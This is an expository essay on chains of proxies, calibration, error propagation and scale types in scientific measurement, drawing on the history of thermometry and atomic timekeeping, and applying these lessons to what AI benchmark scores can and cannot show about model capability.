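# Chains of proxies in scientific measurement, and what they imply for measuring AI ability with benchmarks

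## What a proxy is and how measurements are chained together

People who build, buy, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often claim that one model is more capable than another because it scored higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The model is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a request. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Separate software, called the harness, gives the model its prompts and tools, runs it on the items and collects its answers.

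Such a test produces a count of correct answers. Suppose that model A answers 78 of 100 items correctly and model B answers 71. Nobody can observe capability directly, so anyone who makes a claim about the models' capability uses these counts in its place.

Scientists often use proxies. A proxy is something people observe in place of the quantity they want to know, because they believe the two vary together. The quantity they want to know is the target quantity, which metrologists (specialists in the science of measurement) call the measurand. The standard vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured".

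A proxy often stands in for another proxy. When a parent takes a child's temperature with a mercury thermometer, the height of the mercury stands in for the mercury's temperature, which stands in for the temperature under the tongue, which stands in for the temperature deep in the body. A series of proxies like this, ending at the target quantity, is a chain. Each step, together with the assumption that justifies it, is a link. The parent assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms, that the thermometer stayed in the mouth long enough, and that the child has not just had a cold drink. If the child has just had one, the reading will be wrong however carefully the parent reads the scale.

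The claim about models A and B rests on a longer chain. The model's answers yield a score, the score stands in for ability in a domain such as programming, and ability in several domains stands in for general ability. People then use general ability to predict how the model would do in real work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of AI safety benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in which researchers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, and then reduce the model's output to a number. In 68% of the benchmarks surveyed, each test is an isolated exchange of one prompt and one reply, which is not how AI systems operate where safety is critical. Anyone who relies on such a score has to assume that behaviour in one exchange predicts behaviour over many.

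*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators may confuse the criterion they set out to assess with the metric used to quantify it. Once they do, they can no longer ask whether the metric is suitable.

### Readings and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading, or indication, is the final state of the instrument, such as a mark on a scale, digits on a display, or ticks on a multiple-choice form. Even when the reading is a number, it describes the instrument. An outcome is a claim about the object that someone infers from the reading, for example, that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%.

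A metal ruler shows the difference. Most instruments for measuring length have a reference temperature of 20 °C, according to ISO (2022), the international standard on the subject. Suppose an aluminium ruler is accurate at 20 °C, and a machinist uses it at 30 °C to measure a steel rod. The end of the rod lines up exactly with the 1,000 mm mark, so the reading is 1,000 mm.

The ruler has expanded in the heat. Keyence's *Temperature and Measurement*, a guide from a maker of measuring equipment, gives the expansion of aluminium as 23 millionths of its length per degree. Over ten degrees this is 230 millionths, so the marks at 0 and 1,000 mm are now 1,000.23 mm apart, which is the rod's length in the warm workshop. The steel rod has expanded too, by roughly 11 millionths per degree, so at 20 °C it would be about 1,000.12 mm long.

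Which of these lengths is right depends on the target quantity. If the rod has to fit a gap in the warm workshop today, the right length is 1,000.23 mm. If a drawing specifies the length at 20 °C, as engineering drawings normally do, it is 1,000.12 mm. JCGM uses a similar case, a steel rod at 23 °C whose length at 20 °C is the measurand, to show why correction is necessary. A fifth of a millimetre matters to someone fitting a bearing, though a carpenter can ignore it.

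To get from the reading to either outcome, the machinist needed to know that the instrument was aluminium and accurate at 20 °C, that the object was steel, and that the surroundings had been at 30 °C for long enough to warm both pieces through. Philosophers of measurement call a simplified description of all this a model of the measurement process, shortened here to "measurement model" to avoid confusion with AI models. Eran Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) describes outcomes as the product of "a chain of inferences" from readings. The inferences depend on how one represents the device, the object and the environment, so the same reading yields a different outcome under different assumptions. Measurement always requires a measurement model, and even a machinist who simply writes down 1,000 mm is using one in which heat makes no difference.

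The same distinction applies to tests of ability. In a questionnaire on English comprehension, the raw score is the reading and the person's level of comprehension is the outcome. Psychologists connect the two with a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the item's difficulty and the person's ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a model that fits the answers well does not settle what the questionnaire measures. Establishing what it measures is the problem of construct validity.

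For models A and B, 78 and 71 are readings, and "A is more capable" is an outcome. The measurement model that connects them has to cover the items, the AI models and the test conditions, including the wording of the prompts and the tools and time the harness allowed. Someone who reports only the two numbers has assumed that none of these conditions affected the comparison.

### Calibration and traceability

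The machinist assumed that the ruler was accurate at 20 °C. Somebody had to establish that by calibration, which JCGM defines as a two-step operation. The first step compares the instrument's readings with standards whose values and uncertainties are known. The second uses that comparison to convert later readings into results. For example, a technician might lay the ruler against a metal block of known length, note the reading at the end of the block, and correct later readings accordingly.

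The block is an anchor, a case whose value is fixed independently of the instrument under test. A good anchor can replace part of the measurement model. *Precise linear measurements using a calibrated reference workpiece without temperature measurements* (Tutsch, 2018) proposes using a reference piece of known length, instead of a thermometer, to correct for the expansion of both the workpiece and the instrument's scale.

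The block's own length also had to be established, which leads to what metrologists call traceability. *Metrological Traceability*, written by Possolo, Bruce and Watters for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the official definition. A measurement result is traceable if a documented, unbroken series of calibrations relates it to a stated reference, and each calibration contributes to the uncertainty of the result. In a typical case NIST describes, an instrument company sends its reference standard to NIST, which returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses that reference to maintain its working standard, and uses the working standard to calibrate the units it supplies to customers. After a suitable interval, the customers send their units back to be recalibrated.

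Each comparison adds uncertainty. Before the kilogram's redefinition in 2019, the reference for all mass measurements was a single metal cylinder, and calibrating standards much lighter than a kilogram required many successive comparisons. Possolo and colleagues note that the uncertainty grew in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Traceability is a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument or laboratory, so using a ruler that NIST has calibrated isn't enough to make a measurement traceable. A traceable result can still be mistaken or too uncertain for its purpose. Each calibration compares values of the same quantity, such as length, whereas most links in a chain of proxies go from one quantity to a different one. For example, a child's height is only a rough proxy for age, even if the height measurement is traceable.

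Counts need standards too, including benchmark scores, which are counts of correct answers. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who examines 100 white blood cells and finds 63 neutrophils, a common type of white cell. This count relies on two standards, the sequence of whole numbers and a definition of a neutrophil with enough pictures and descriptions to cover the variety of real ones. Even with these standards, the technician should report 63 give or take 8, because another smear of the same person's blood would give a somewhat different count. In a benchmark, the scoring rule defines a correct answer, as the pictures and descriptions define a neutrophil. If two laboratories use different scoring rules, they are counting different things.

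AI testing has little of this apparatus. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the field rarely engages with modern measurement theory and has little metrology. Evaluators use baselines, such as an earlier model's score on the same items, which help put a score in context. But such a baseline comes from the same benchmark, so it cannot serve as an anchor. Metrologists have begun to take an interest in AI. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a November 2025 workshop on AI, and one of the main conclusions was that the two communities need a shared terminology.

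### Random, systematic and shared error

When measuring the rod ten times, the machinist judges the position between two marks slightly differently each time, so the readings differ a little. This is random error, which JCGM defines as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when one repeats the measurement. The expansion of the ruler shifts all ten readings by the same amount. This is systematic error, which JCGM defines as the part that stays constant or varies predictably on repetition. The machinist can correct a systematic error with a known cause, as in the calculation above, but an unknown one stays in the result.

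Averaging ten readings reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. A long series of careful repetitions can produce a figure that is very stable and still wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* makes this criticism of benchmarks that report a margin of variation next to the score, because the margin reflects instability within the test and not whether the score tracks harm in the world.

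Using more instruments does not always make a measurement more accurate. If ten machinists measure the rod with ten different aluminium rulers in the same warm workshop, their results will agree closely, but all will be wrong by about 0.23 mm. This is a shared error, meaning one that enters several measurements from the same source. Averaging the measurements does not remove it, and close agreement does not rule it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses what automated research systems should record about their measurements, therefore recommends independent measurement with different instruments or physical principles. In this example, a ruler made of an alloy that barely expands would reveal the error.

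Benchmark scores can contain all three kinds of error. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so two runs on the same items can produce different scores, which is random error. A harness that cuts off long answers produces a systematic error, which recurs on every run. If an evaluator uses the same harness for five benchmarks, the error is shared, and averaging the five scores does not reduce it.

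A comparison can sometimes be accurate even when an error makes the individual results wrong. If the harness lowers the scores of models A and B by the same number of items, A's lead of seven items doesn't change. But if A tends to write long answers and B short ones, the harness lowers A's score more, and the gap between the scores is partly due to the harness.

### What kind of claim a scale permits

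Even a score free of error supports only certain statements, depending on its type of scale. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only the order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and any other set of increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well.

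On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the quantity. Celsius is the standard example. If a room warms from 10 to 20 °C and then from 20 to 40 °C, the second rise is twice the first. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, which is far from double. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from a true zero. In kelvins, the temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object's temperature is roughly 10% higher.

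| Scale | What the numbers carry | Example | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Mohs hardness | "better" |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Celsius | "twice the improvement" |
| Ratio | Order, differences and proportions | Kelvin | "twice as good" |

An ordinal result, which only puts things in order, is still a measurement. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) keeps this position. People go wrong when they make a claim that needs a stronger scale than the one they have.

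A model that answers twice as many benchmark items correctly does not necessarily have twice the ability, even though the count of correct answers is on a ratio scale. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Model A solves half of the easy items and no hard ones, model B solves all the easy ones and no hard ones, and model C solves everything. They score 40, 80 and 100, so the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. If the benchmark instead had 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, the same three models would score 10, 20 and 100, and the gap between B and C would be eight times the gap between A and B.

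Only the order of the models stayed the same when the items changed, so "better" is the only one of the three claims that these scores could support. The order stayed the same because C solves everything that B solves, and B solves everything that A solves. A model D that was good at the hard items but often failed the easy ones could rank above or below B, depending on how many of each the benchmark's makers happened to include.

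## How scientists justify a link they cannot check directly

### The coordination problem

The parent with the mercury thermometer assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, someone would have to warm the mercury in equal steps of temperature and see whether it rose by the same amount each time. But they would need a thermometer to know that the steps were equal. A second mercury thermometer would agree with the first whether or not mercury expands evenly, and an alcohol thermometer would raise the same question about alcohol.

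To infer a quantity X from a proxy Y, scientists need a law, X = f(Y). To test whether f has the right form, they would need values of both X and Y, but nobody has values of X. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike). The explanation here follows NYU's lecture notes on his book about the history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

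Other philosophers call this the coordination problem, and it also arises for quantities other than temperature. In Tal's example, physicists need reliable measurements of mass to test a theory of mass, but to show that the measurements are reliable, they already need to know how mass relates to force and motion.

The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different fluids disagree. Suppose a maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer, then divides the distance between the marks on each into 100 equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 °C and the water one reads 26 °C.

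The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 to define a quantity by the operation that measures it. On that view, the three thermometers measure three different quantities and none is wrong. Tal objects that this makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Ernst Mach had earlier argued that the choice of fluid is a convention, and that until people choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about whether two temperature intervals are equal. But Mach's account leaves out how far experiments narrowed the choice, as the history of the thermometer shows.

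### From sensation to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch, on the assumption that things which feel hotter are hotter. They had nothing to check this against.

Scientists noticed that fluids swell when things feel hot, and built thermoscopes, devices that show the swelling but have no numbered scale. Anyone who relied on a thermoscope assumed that the fluid and the skin were responding to the same thing, and the only support for this was that the two usually agreed. Yet scientists soon used the thermoscope to correct the sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the fluid in the thermoscope stays at one level. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter but are actually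 warmer in summer.

Chang uses a "principle of respect" to explain how people can use an instrument to overrule the only evidence in its favour. People who adopt a new standard keep its agreement with the old one as far as is plausible, but may still use the new standard to correct the old one. Here they had a good reason to overrule touch, since the same water cannot be both warm and cool. Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may then correct it.

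A thermoscope shows only which of two temperatures is higher. To get numbers, makers needed fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's list of proposed fixed points includes melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a hand held still could endure. Makers could use a thermoscope to detect a bad fixed point, because the fluid would stand at different levels on different occasions.

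For more than a century, scientists had trouble using boiling water as a fixed point for thermometers, though it had looked like a good candidate. In 1776, when the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on the subject, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. But the vessel also affected the boiling point. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000 °C in metal and at 101.232 °C in glass, and that dropping iron filings into the glass vessel lowered it to 100.000 °C. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2 °C before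 it boiled.

The committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100 °C even when the water below was above 105 °C. People who used this steam point assumed that steam at standard pressure always has the same temperature, and they justified this by the fact that the readings repeated. The steam point gave thermometer makers a common mark to replace the ones they had each been using.

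Around 1880 John Aitken discovered one reason why the steam point had been steady. Without dust in the air, steam can cool below its usual condensation temperature without condensing. Ordinary air is dusty, and nobody had thought to filter it. The scale had therefore depended on a condition that its users did not know about but that nearly always held.

### Which fluid to trust

After scientists settled on two fixed points for the thermometer, they still had to choose a fluid to measure the temperatures between them. De Luc calculated that mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a true temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. In the mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

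De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which John Dalton denied. The theory of heat that Dalton accepted implied that the mixture was warmer than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy's rival theory implied that it was colder. De Luc could not refute either theory without knowing the mixture's real temperature, which was the quantity in dispute.

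Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter who published his results in 1847, set an easier test. Whatever the true temperature is, thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Chang's term for this is comparability. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
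| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In a mercury thermometer, the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. At the top of the range, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault also compared two air thermometers, one holding air at roughly three-quarters of the pressure of the other. They never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340 °C. He concluded that the air thermometer was the only one to trust at high temperatures.

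This test required no theory of heat, but it assumed what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. No experiment could establish that principle, but without it there would be no reason to see a problem when two thermometers disagreed.

NYU describes how Regnault used the old standard to help build the new one. Part of the air in his apparatus sat in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with a mercury thermometer, the type that had just failed. This was acceptable because the tubes held little air and stayed at moderate temperatures, where mercury thermometers work well, so the error in the final reading was small.

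Comparability cannot show that a type of thermometer is accurate. If air itself expanded unevenly, all air thermometers would share the error and still agree with each other. Several types might also pass the test yet disagree with one another. When Regnault filled a thermometer with another gas, it read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320 °C.

A scale can also fail outside the range where people have tested it. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin mistakenly recorded an air temperature of −120 °F because the mercury in his thermometer had frozen, as NYU explains. To find the temperature at which mercury freezes, scientists needed instruments that did not depend on liquid mercury. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, a device that turns a difference in temperature into an electrical signal.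 All gave about −40 °C. None of these instruments had a proven scale at such temperatures, but they work in different ways, so their errors were unlikely to all lead to the same figure.

### An absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and he based it on the theory of heat engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot had described an ideal engine that takes in heat at a high temperature, does work, gives out heat at a lower temperature, and can run equally well in reverse. Its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, whether it contains air, steam or any other substance.

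In 1848 Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat descending by one degree always yields the same amount of work. But Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, like water through a mill. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine converts some of the heat into work, and in 1854 Thomson published a new definition:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If an engine takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the hotter temperature is four-thirds of the colder one.

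Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson needed another way to connect the definition with a real instrument. According to the theory, a gas thermometer gives the absolute temperature exactly if its gas, when expanding at constant temperature, turns all the heat it absorbs into work. Joule and Thomson tested how closely real gases meet this condition by forcing them through a narrow opening. A gas that met it would come out at the temperature at which it went in, but real air came out slightly cooler. They used the amount of cooling to calculate the air thermometer's error. The corrections were 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees at 300 °C, according to NYU. The air thermometer, which Regnault had chosen without any theory, was therefore very close to the theoretical scale.

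There was still a circle, because Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by repeated correction. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, and φ a small number for the gas's departure from the ideal. From Joule and Thomson's results they estimated that

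φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula calls for the absolute temperature T, which is the unknown, so they put in the air thermometer's reading instead. They then used φ to correct the thermometer, and could repeat the calculation with the corrected reading.

This is reasonable because φ is small, about 0.00013 at 300 °C and standard pressure. If the temperature put into the formula is wrong by 0.4 degrees, φ changes by about 0.2% of its value, and the corrected temperature changes by less than 0.0002 degrees. If φ were large, the errors might grow with each round of correction instead of shrinking. Strictly, someone has to show that the corrections shrink for every gas, and Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction.

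### Universal time

Timekeepers face the same problem today. Coordinated universal time (UTC) is the reference for the world's clocks. Its unit, the second, is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero. Nobody can observe an atom at absolute zero, so laboratories run their best caesium clocks at ordinary temperatures and use physical models to calculate what the rate would be under the defined conditions. For example, they correct for the heat radiation around the atoms and for the effect of gravity on time.

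These clocks are too complex to run continuously, so a larger group of simpler atomic clocks keeps time from day to day. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) collects data from about 450 of them and computes a weighted average. According to BIPM's *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time*, the bureau seeks only stability at this step and does not try to match the official length of the second.

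The BIPM gives a clock more weight in its average if the clock's rate has been predictable over the past twelve months. The formula in Panfilo's *UTC and UTCr algorithms* implies that, with 400 clocks, no single clock can have more than 1.5% of the weight. But the BIPM judges predictability against that same average, which the most heavily weighted clocks dominate. If those clocks all drifted in the same way, the average would drift with them, and each would still look stable.

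Clocks that agree with each other can still drift together. In 2025, about 94% of the weight in the average of atomic clocks kept by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) belonged to hydrogen masers, which keep time very smoothly but tend to drift. A report for 2011–2015 by the International Association of Geodesy records that the average had been drifting against the best caesium clocks, and that the BIPM introduced a new method of predicting clock rates in August 2011 to deal with it. Comparing the averaged clocks only with each other would not have revealed this drift. The BIPM now estimates and removes each maser's drift every month, using a time scale that includes the independent frequency standards.

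The BIPM also uses about 26 of these standards, not all of them based on caesium, to keep the average at the right rate. Observatoire de Paris' *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) describes a strontium clock that calibrated international atomic time from April 2025 to April 2026 with an uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, or one second in 160 million years. An error in the model of the caesium atom would not affect strontium in the same way, though physicists first had to compare the two atoms to express strontium's frequency in seconds.

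Universal time also illustrates the principle of respect and its limits. Since 1972 timekeepers have inserted 27 leap seconds to keep it within 0.9 seconds of the older standard, the Earth's rotation. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to end this practice. From 20 May 2027 the permitted gap will be one hour, according to *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. The Earth's rotation is too irregular to correct atomic clocks, and leap seconds had been disrupting telecommunications and other systems.

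### What success shows

Philosophers disagree about what such successes prove. Chang and Bas van Fraassen think they prove coherence, meaning that the instruments, the corrections and the theory fit together better than before. Nobody can compare a temperature scale with temperature itself, because we can only access temperature through some instrument. Chang therefore writes that truth, "in the sense of correspondence to reality, is beyond our reach". Tal took a similar view in a 2014 paper on universal time. He held that knowing the clocks are stable is knowing how instruments behave, and that nobody can separate nature's contribution from the timekeepers'.

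Isaac accepts the history but argues that successful measurement reveals something about the world beyond the instruments. The main evidence is convergence, in which methods with different assumptions lead to the same number. The classic case is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the random jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, using Albert Einstein's theory of that motion. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on oil drops to find the charge of one electron, and divided it into the known charge of a mole of electrons:

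96,500 coulombs ÷ (1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6.0 × 10²³

Perrin estimated Avogadro's number from the random jiggling of small particles, which Millikan treated as a disturbance in his own measurements. Other physicists reached similar values from the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. They all assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement does not independently prove that assumption, but none of them assumed the value of Avogadro's number.

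Isaac also argues from precision. People can always make a classification work by redrawing its categories, as astronomers did when they excluded Pluto from the planets, but they can't do this with numbers, because the distance between 100.0 and 101.2 is fixed before anyone boils any water. If nature were not stable at the point where they measure, no choice of convention would make the readings agree.

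The argument from precision is the weaker of the two, because repeated measurements can agree closely and still share a systematic error. Millikan's best-known value for the electron's charge, published in 1913, was given to four figures but was about 0.6% too low because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the oil-drop experiment with the same viscosity value could not reveal the mistake. Physicists discovered it around 1930, when X-ray measurements of crystals gave a different value for the charge.

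That episode supports the argument from convergence, but it also shows that the argument depends heavily on the methods being independent. Perrin's and Millikan's methods were less independent than they look, because both used Stokes's law, the formula for the drag on a small sphere moving through a fluid. An error in that formula could have affected both results. The methods based on radiation and the sky did not use it, so they make the case much stronger.

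Coherentists explain well how measurement can start without a secure foundation, but they have more trouble with agreement like that among the drifting clocks. Jalloh, who writes on calibration in physics, objects that coherentism leaves a risk of systemic error. A coherentist can reply that the caesium standards belong to the system too, so the drift was a failure of coherence. That reply is fair, but it implies that an agreement is worth more when a shared error would have been likely to break it.

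Isaac concludes only that convergence shows there is a stable point, not what that point represents. Users of the steam point, for example, had found a real regularity but misunderstood its cause. The argument also applies only where distances between values are meaningful, so it offers little support for an ordinal scale.

### Checks a link can pass

The history yields five checks, each of which can miss certain errors.

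| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Steam gives the same reading each time | An error that recurs, or a hidden condition such as dusty air |
| Agreement within a type | Air thermometers at different densities | An error common to the type |
| Agreement across types | Air, alcohol and a thermocouple at mercury's freezing point | An error in an assumption that the types share |
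| Independent anchors | Frequency standards for the clock average | Errors far from the anchor, or in the anchor itself |
| A theory that predicts the relation | Thomson's corrections to the air thermometer | An error in the theory, such as Carnot's assumption about heat |

Scientists rarely need all five checks, but a link that has passed only the first two may contain a large error that nobody has had a chance to notice. Independent anchors are often the hardest to get, and almost none exist for AI ability.

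An instrument can fail a check without being faulty. In his doctoral thesis, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), Tal asks when disagreement between instruments is a sign of error and when it means that they measure different quantities. On a cold day, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The hand responds to how fast it loses heat, and metal draws heat away faster than wood. People could have called the disagreement a mistake of the senses, but the hand is a fair instrument for the rate of heat loss.

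## How errors build up along a chain

Even a link that has passed its checks leaves some uncertainty, and the result at the end of a chain includes the uncertainty from every link. The total depends on the size of the error in each link and on whether the errors share a source.

### Adding up uncertainty

The standard formula comes from the guide to measurement uncertainty by JCGM (2008). Suppose that a result y depends on several inputs, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is the standard deviation of the values the input could reasonably have. The uncertainty of the result is then

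u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) rᵢⱼ

The coefficient cᵢ is the amount by which y changes when xᵢ rises by one unit. The correlation between the errors in xᵢ and xⱼ is rᵢⱼ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The first sum has one term for each input, and the second, known as the covariance term, has one for each pair of inputs.

If each link multiplies the previous result by a conversion factor, the formula applies to percentage uncertainties, and every coefficient is 1. Suppose a chain has four links, each uncertain by 3%. If the errors are independent, the covariance term is zero and the total is √(4 × 3²) = 6%. This is less than the sum of the four because some links will probably be too high and others too low. If all four errors come from one source, they shift the result in the same direction, and the total is 4 × 3 = 12%.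 If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the total is about 9.5%.

In an example from JCGM, a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, whose own value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values by the same amount, so the uncertainties add up to 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms, which would make the reference seem about three times as accurate as it is.

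The guide's remedy for correlated inputs is to list their common source as a separate input. For example, if a laboratory used one thermometer to correct two inputs, the thermometer's calibration becomes a third input, and the correlation between the other two disappears. The laboratory can do this only if it knows that both corrections relied on the same thermometer.

A shared error can also cancel. If the error raises the result through one input and lowers it through another, the two inputs' coefficients have opposite signs and the covariance term is negative. This is why a harness that makes two models miss the same number of extra items does not change the gap between their scores.

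When independent errors differ in size, the largest one dominates the total. Three links with errors of 1% and one with an error of 5% give a total error of 5.3%, and eliminating the three smaller errors would only reduce it to 5%. People tend to work on the links they know how to improve, which are often the ones that contribute least to the total error.

The formula covers only the errors that someone has listed. For instance, an evaluator can easily calculate how much a benchmark score would vary with a different sample of items, but that variation is only one of the formula's inputs.

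### When a link is only a correlation

For many links, people know only that the two quantities tend to rise together, as height and age do in children, and have no factor for converting one into the other. They measure how closely the two are related with a correlation coefficient, r.

Suppose that X stands in for Y with a correlation of r₁, and Y stands in for Z with a correlation of r₂. If all three have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

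X = r₁Y + d  and  Z = r₂Y + e

Here d and e are the parts of X and Z that are uncorrelated with Y. Their standard deviations are √(1 − r₁²) and √(1 − r₂²). The correlation between X and Z is r₁r₂ plus the covariance of d and e.

If d and e are unrelated, the correlation from end to end is the product, r₁r₂. This holds when each quantity in the chain depends only on the one before it, so that X adds no information about Z beyond what Y provides. Four links, each with a correlation of 0.8, then give an end-to-end correlation of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

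Without that assumption, the covariance of d and e can be as large as the product of their standard deviations, in either direction. The end-to-end correlation can therefore lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For two links of 0.7, the range is 0.49 ± 0.51, or −0.02 to 1.00. If both links are positive, the correlation between the two ends of the chain is guaranteed to be positive only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. If the links are equally strong, each has to exceed about 0.71.

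In a chain from X to Y to Z, X and Z can be unrelated even when each correlates strongly with Y, and this can happen in ordinary cases. Suppose a course mark is the sum of an essay mark and a laboratory mark, which are independent and have the same variance. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the course mark, but the essay mark is useless for predicting the laboratory mark. At the other extreme, if X and Z contain the same error, they can agree perfectly even though neither is a very good guide to Y.

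In a longer chain, the correlation between the two ends can be even lower. One can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so 0.8 is about 37°. In the worst case the angles add up, and four links of 0.8 make 147°, which gives a correlation of −0.84 between the ends. This would take an unlikely arrangement of errors, and the product of the links' correlations is often a reasonable first guess, though not a cautious one. The only way to find the actual correlation between X and Z is to measure both in the same cases, and even a small sample may be more useful than another careful study of one link.

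### Getting the order right

Often people only want to know which of two things is better. If both the proxy and the target quantity follow the bell-shaped normal distribution jointly, the share of random pairs that the proxy puts in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0.8, this is about 80%. If a link of 0.7 follows and the product rule holds, the correlation falls to 0.56 and the share to 69%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

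| Links of 0.8 | Correlation if the product rule holds | Pairs in the right order | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 67% | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 63% | −0.84 |

These shares are averages over all pairs, many of which are far apart. With a correlation of 0.8, the object with the higher proxy reading really is higher 97% of the time when the two readings differ by two standard deviations, but only 59% of the time when they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. Claims that one leading AI model is better than another usually concern close pairs.

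A correlation also depends on the group measured. Height is a good guide to age among children between 2 and 16, but it is nearly useless among adults. Similarly, a proxy that separates weak objects from strong ones may fail to separate the strong ones from each other.

### Curved links

A link is curved if equal steps in the proxy do not correspond to equal steps in the target. For example, astronomers can work out a star's distance from its parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) is 1 divided by the parallax in arcseconds, so stars with parallaxes of 4, 2 and 1 thousandths of an arcsecond are 250, 500 and 1,000 parsecs away.

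A larger parallax always means a smaller distance, so astronomers can put the stars in order without knowing the formula. Without it, they cannot compare the gaps between stars, because the first gap in parallax is twice the second, but the first gap in distance is half the second. Likewise, if each measure in a chain always rises with the one before it, the order is preserved through any number of links, apart from random error. But comparing the sizes of differences requires knowing the shape of the curve that relates each measure to the next.

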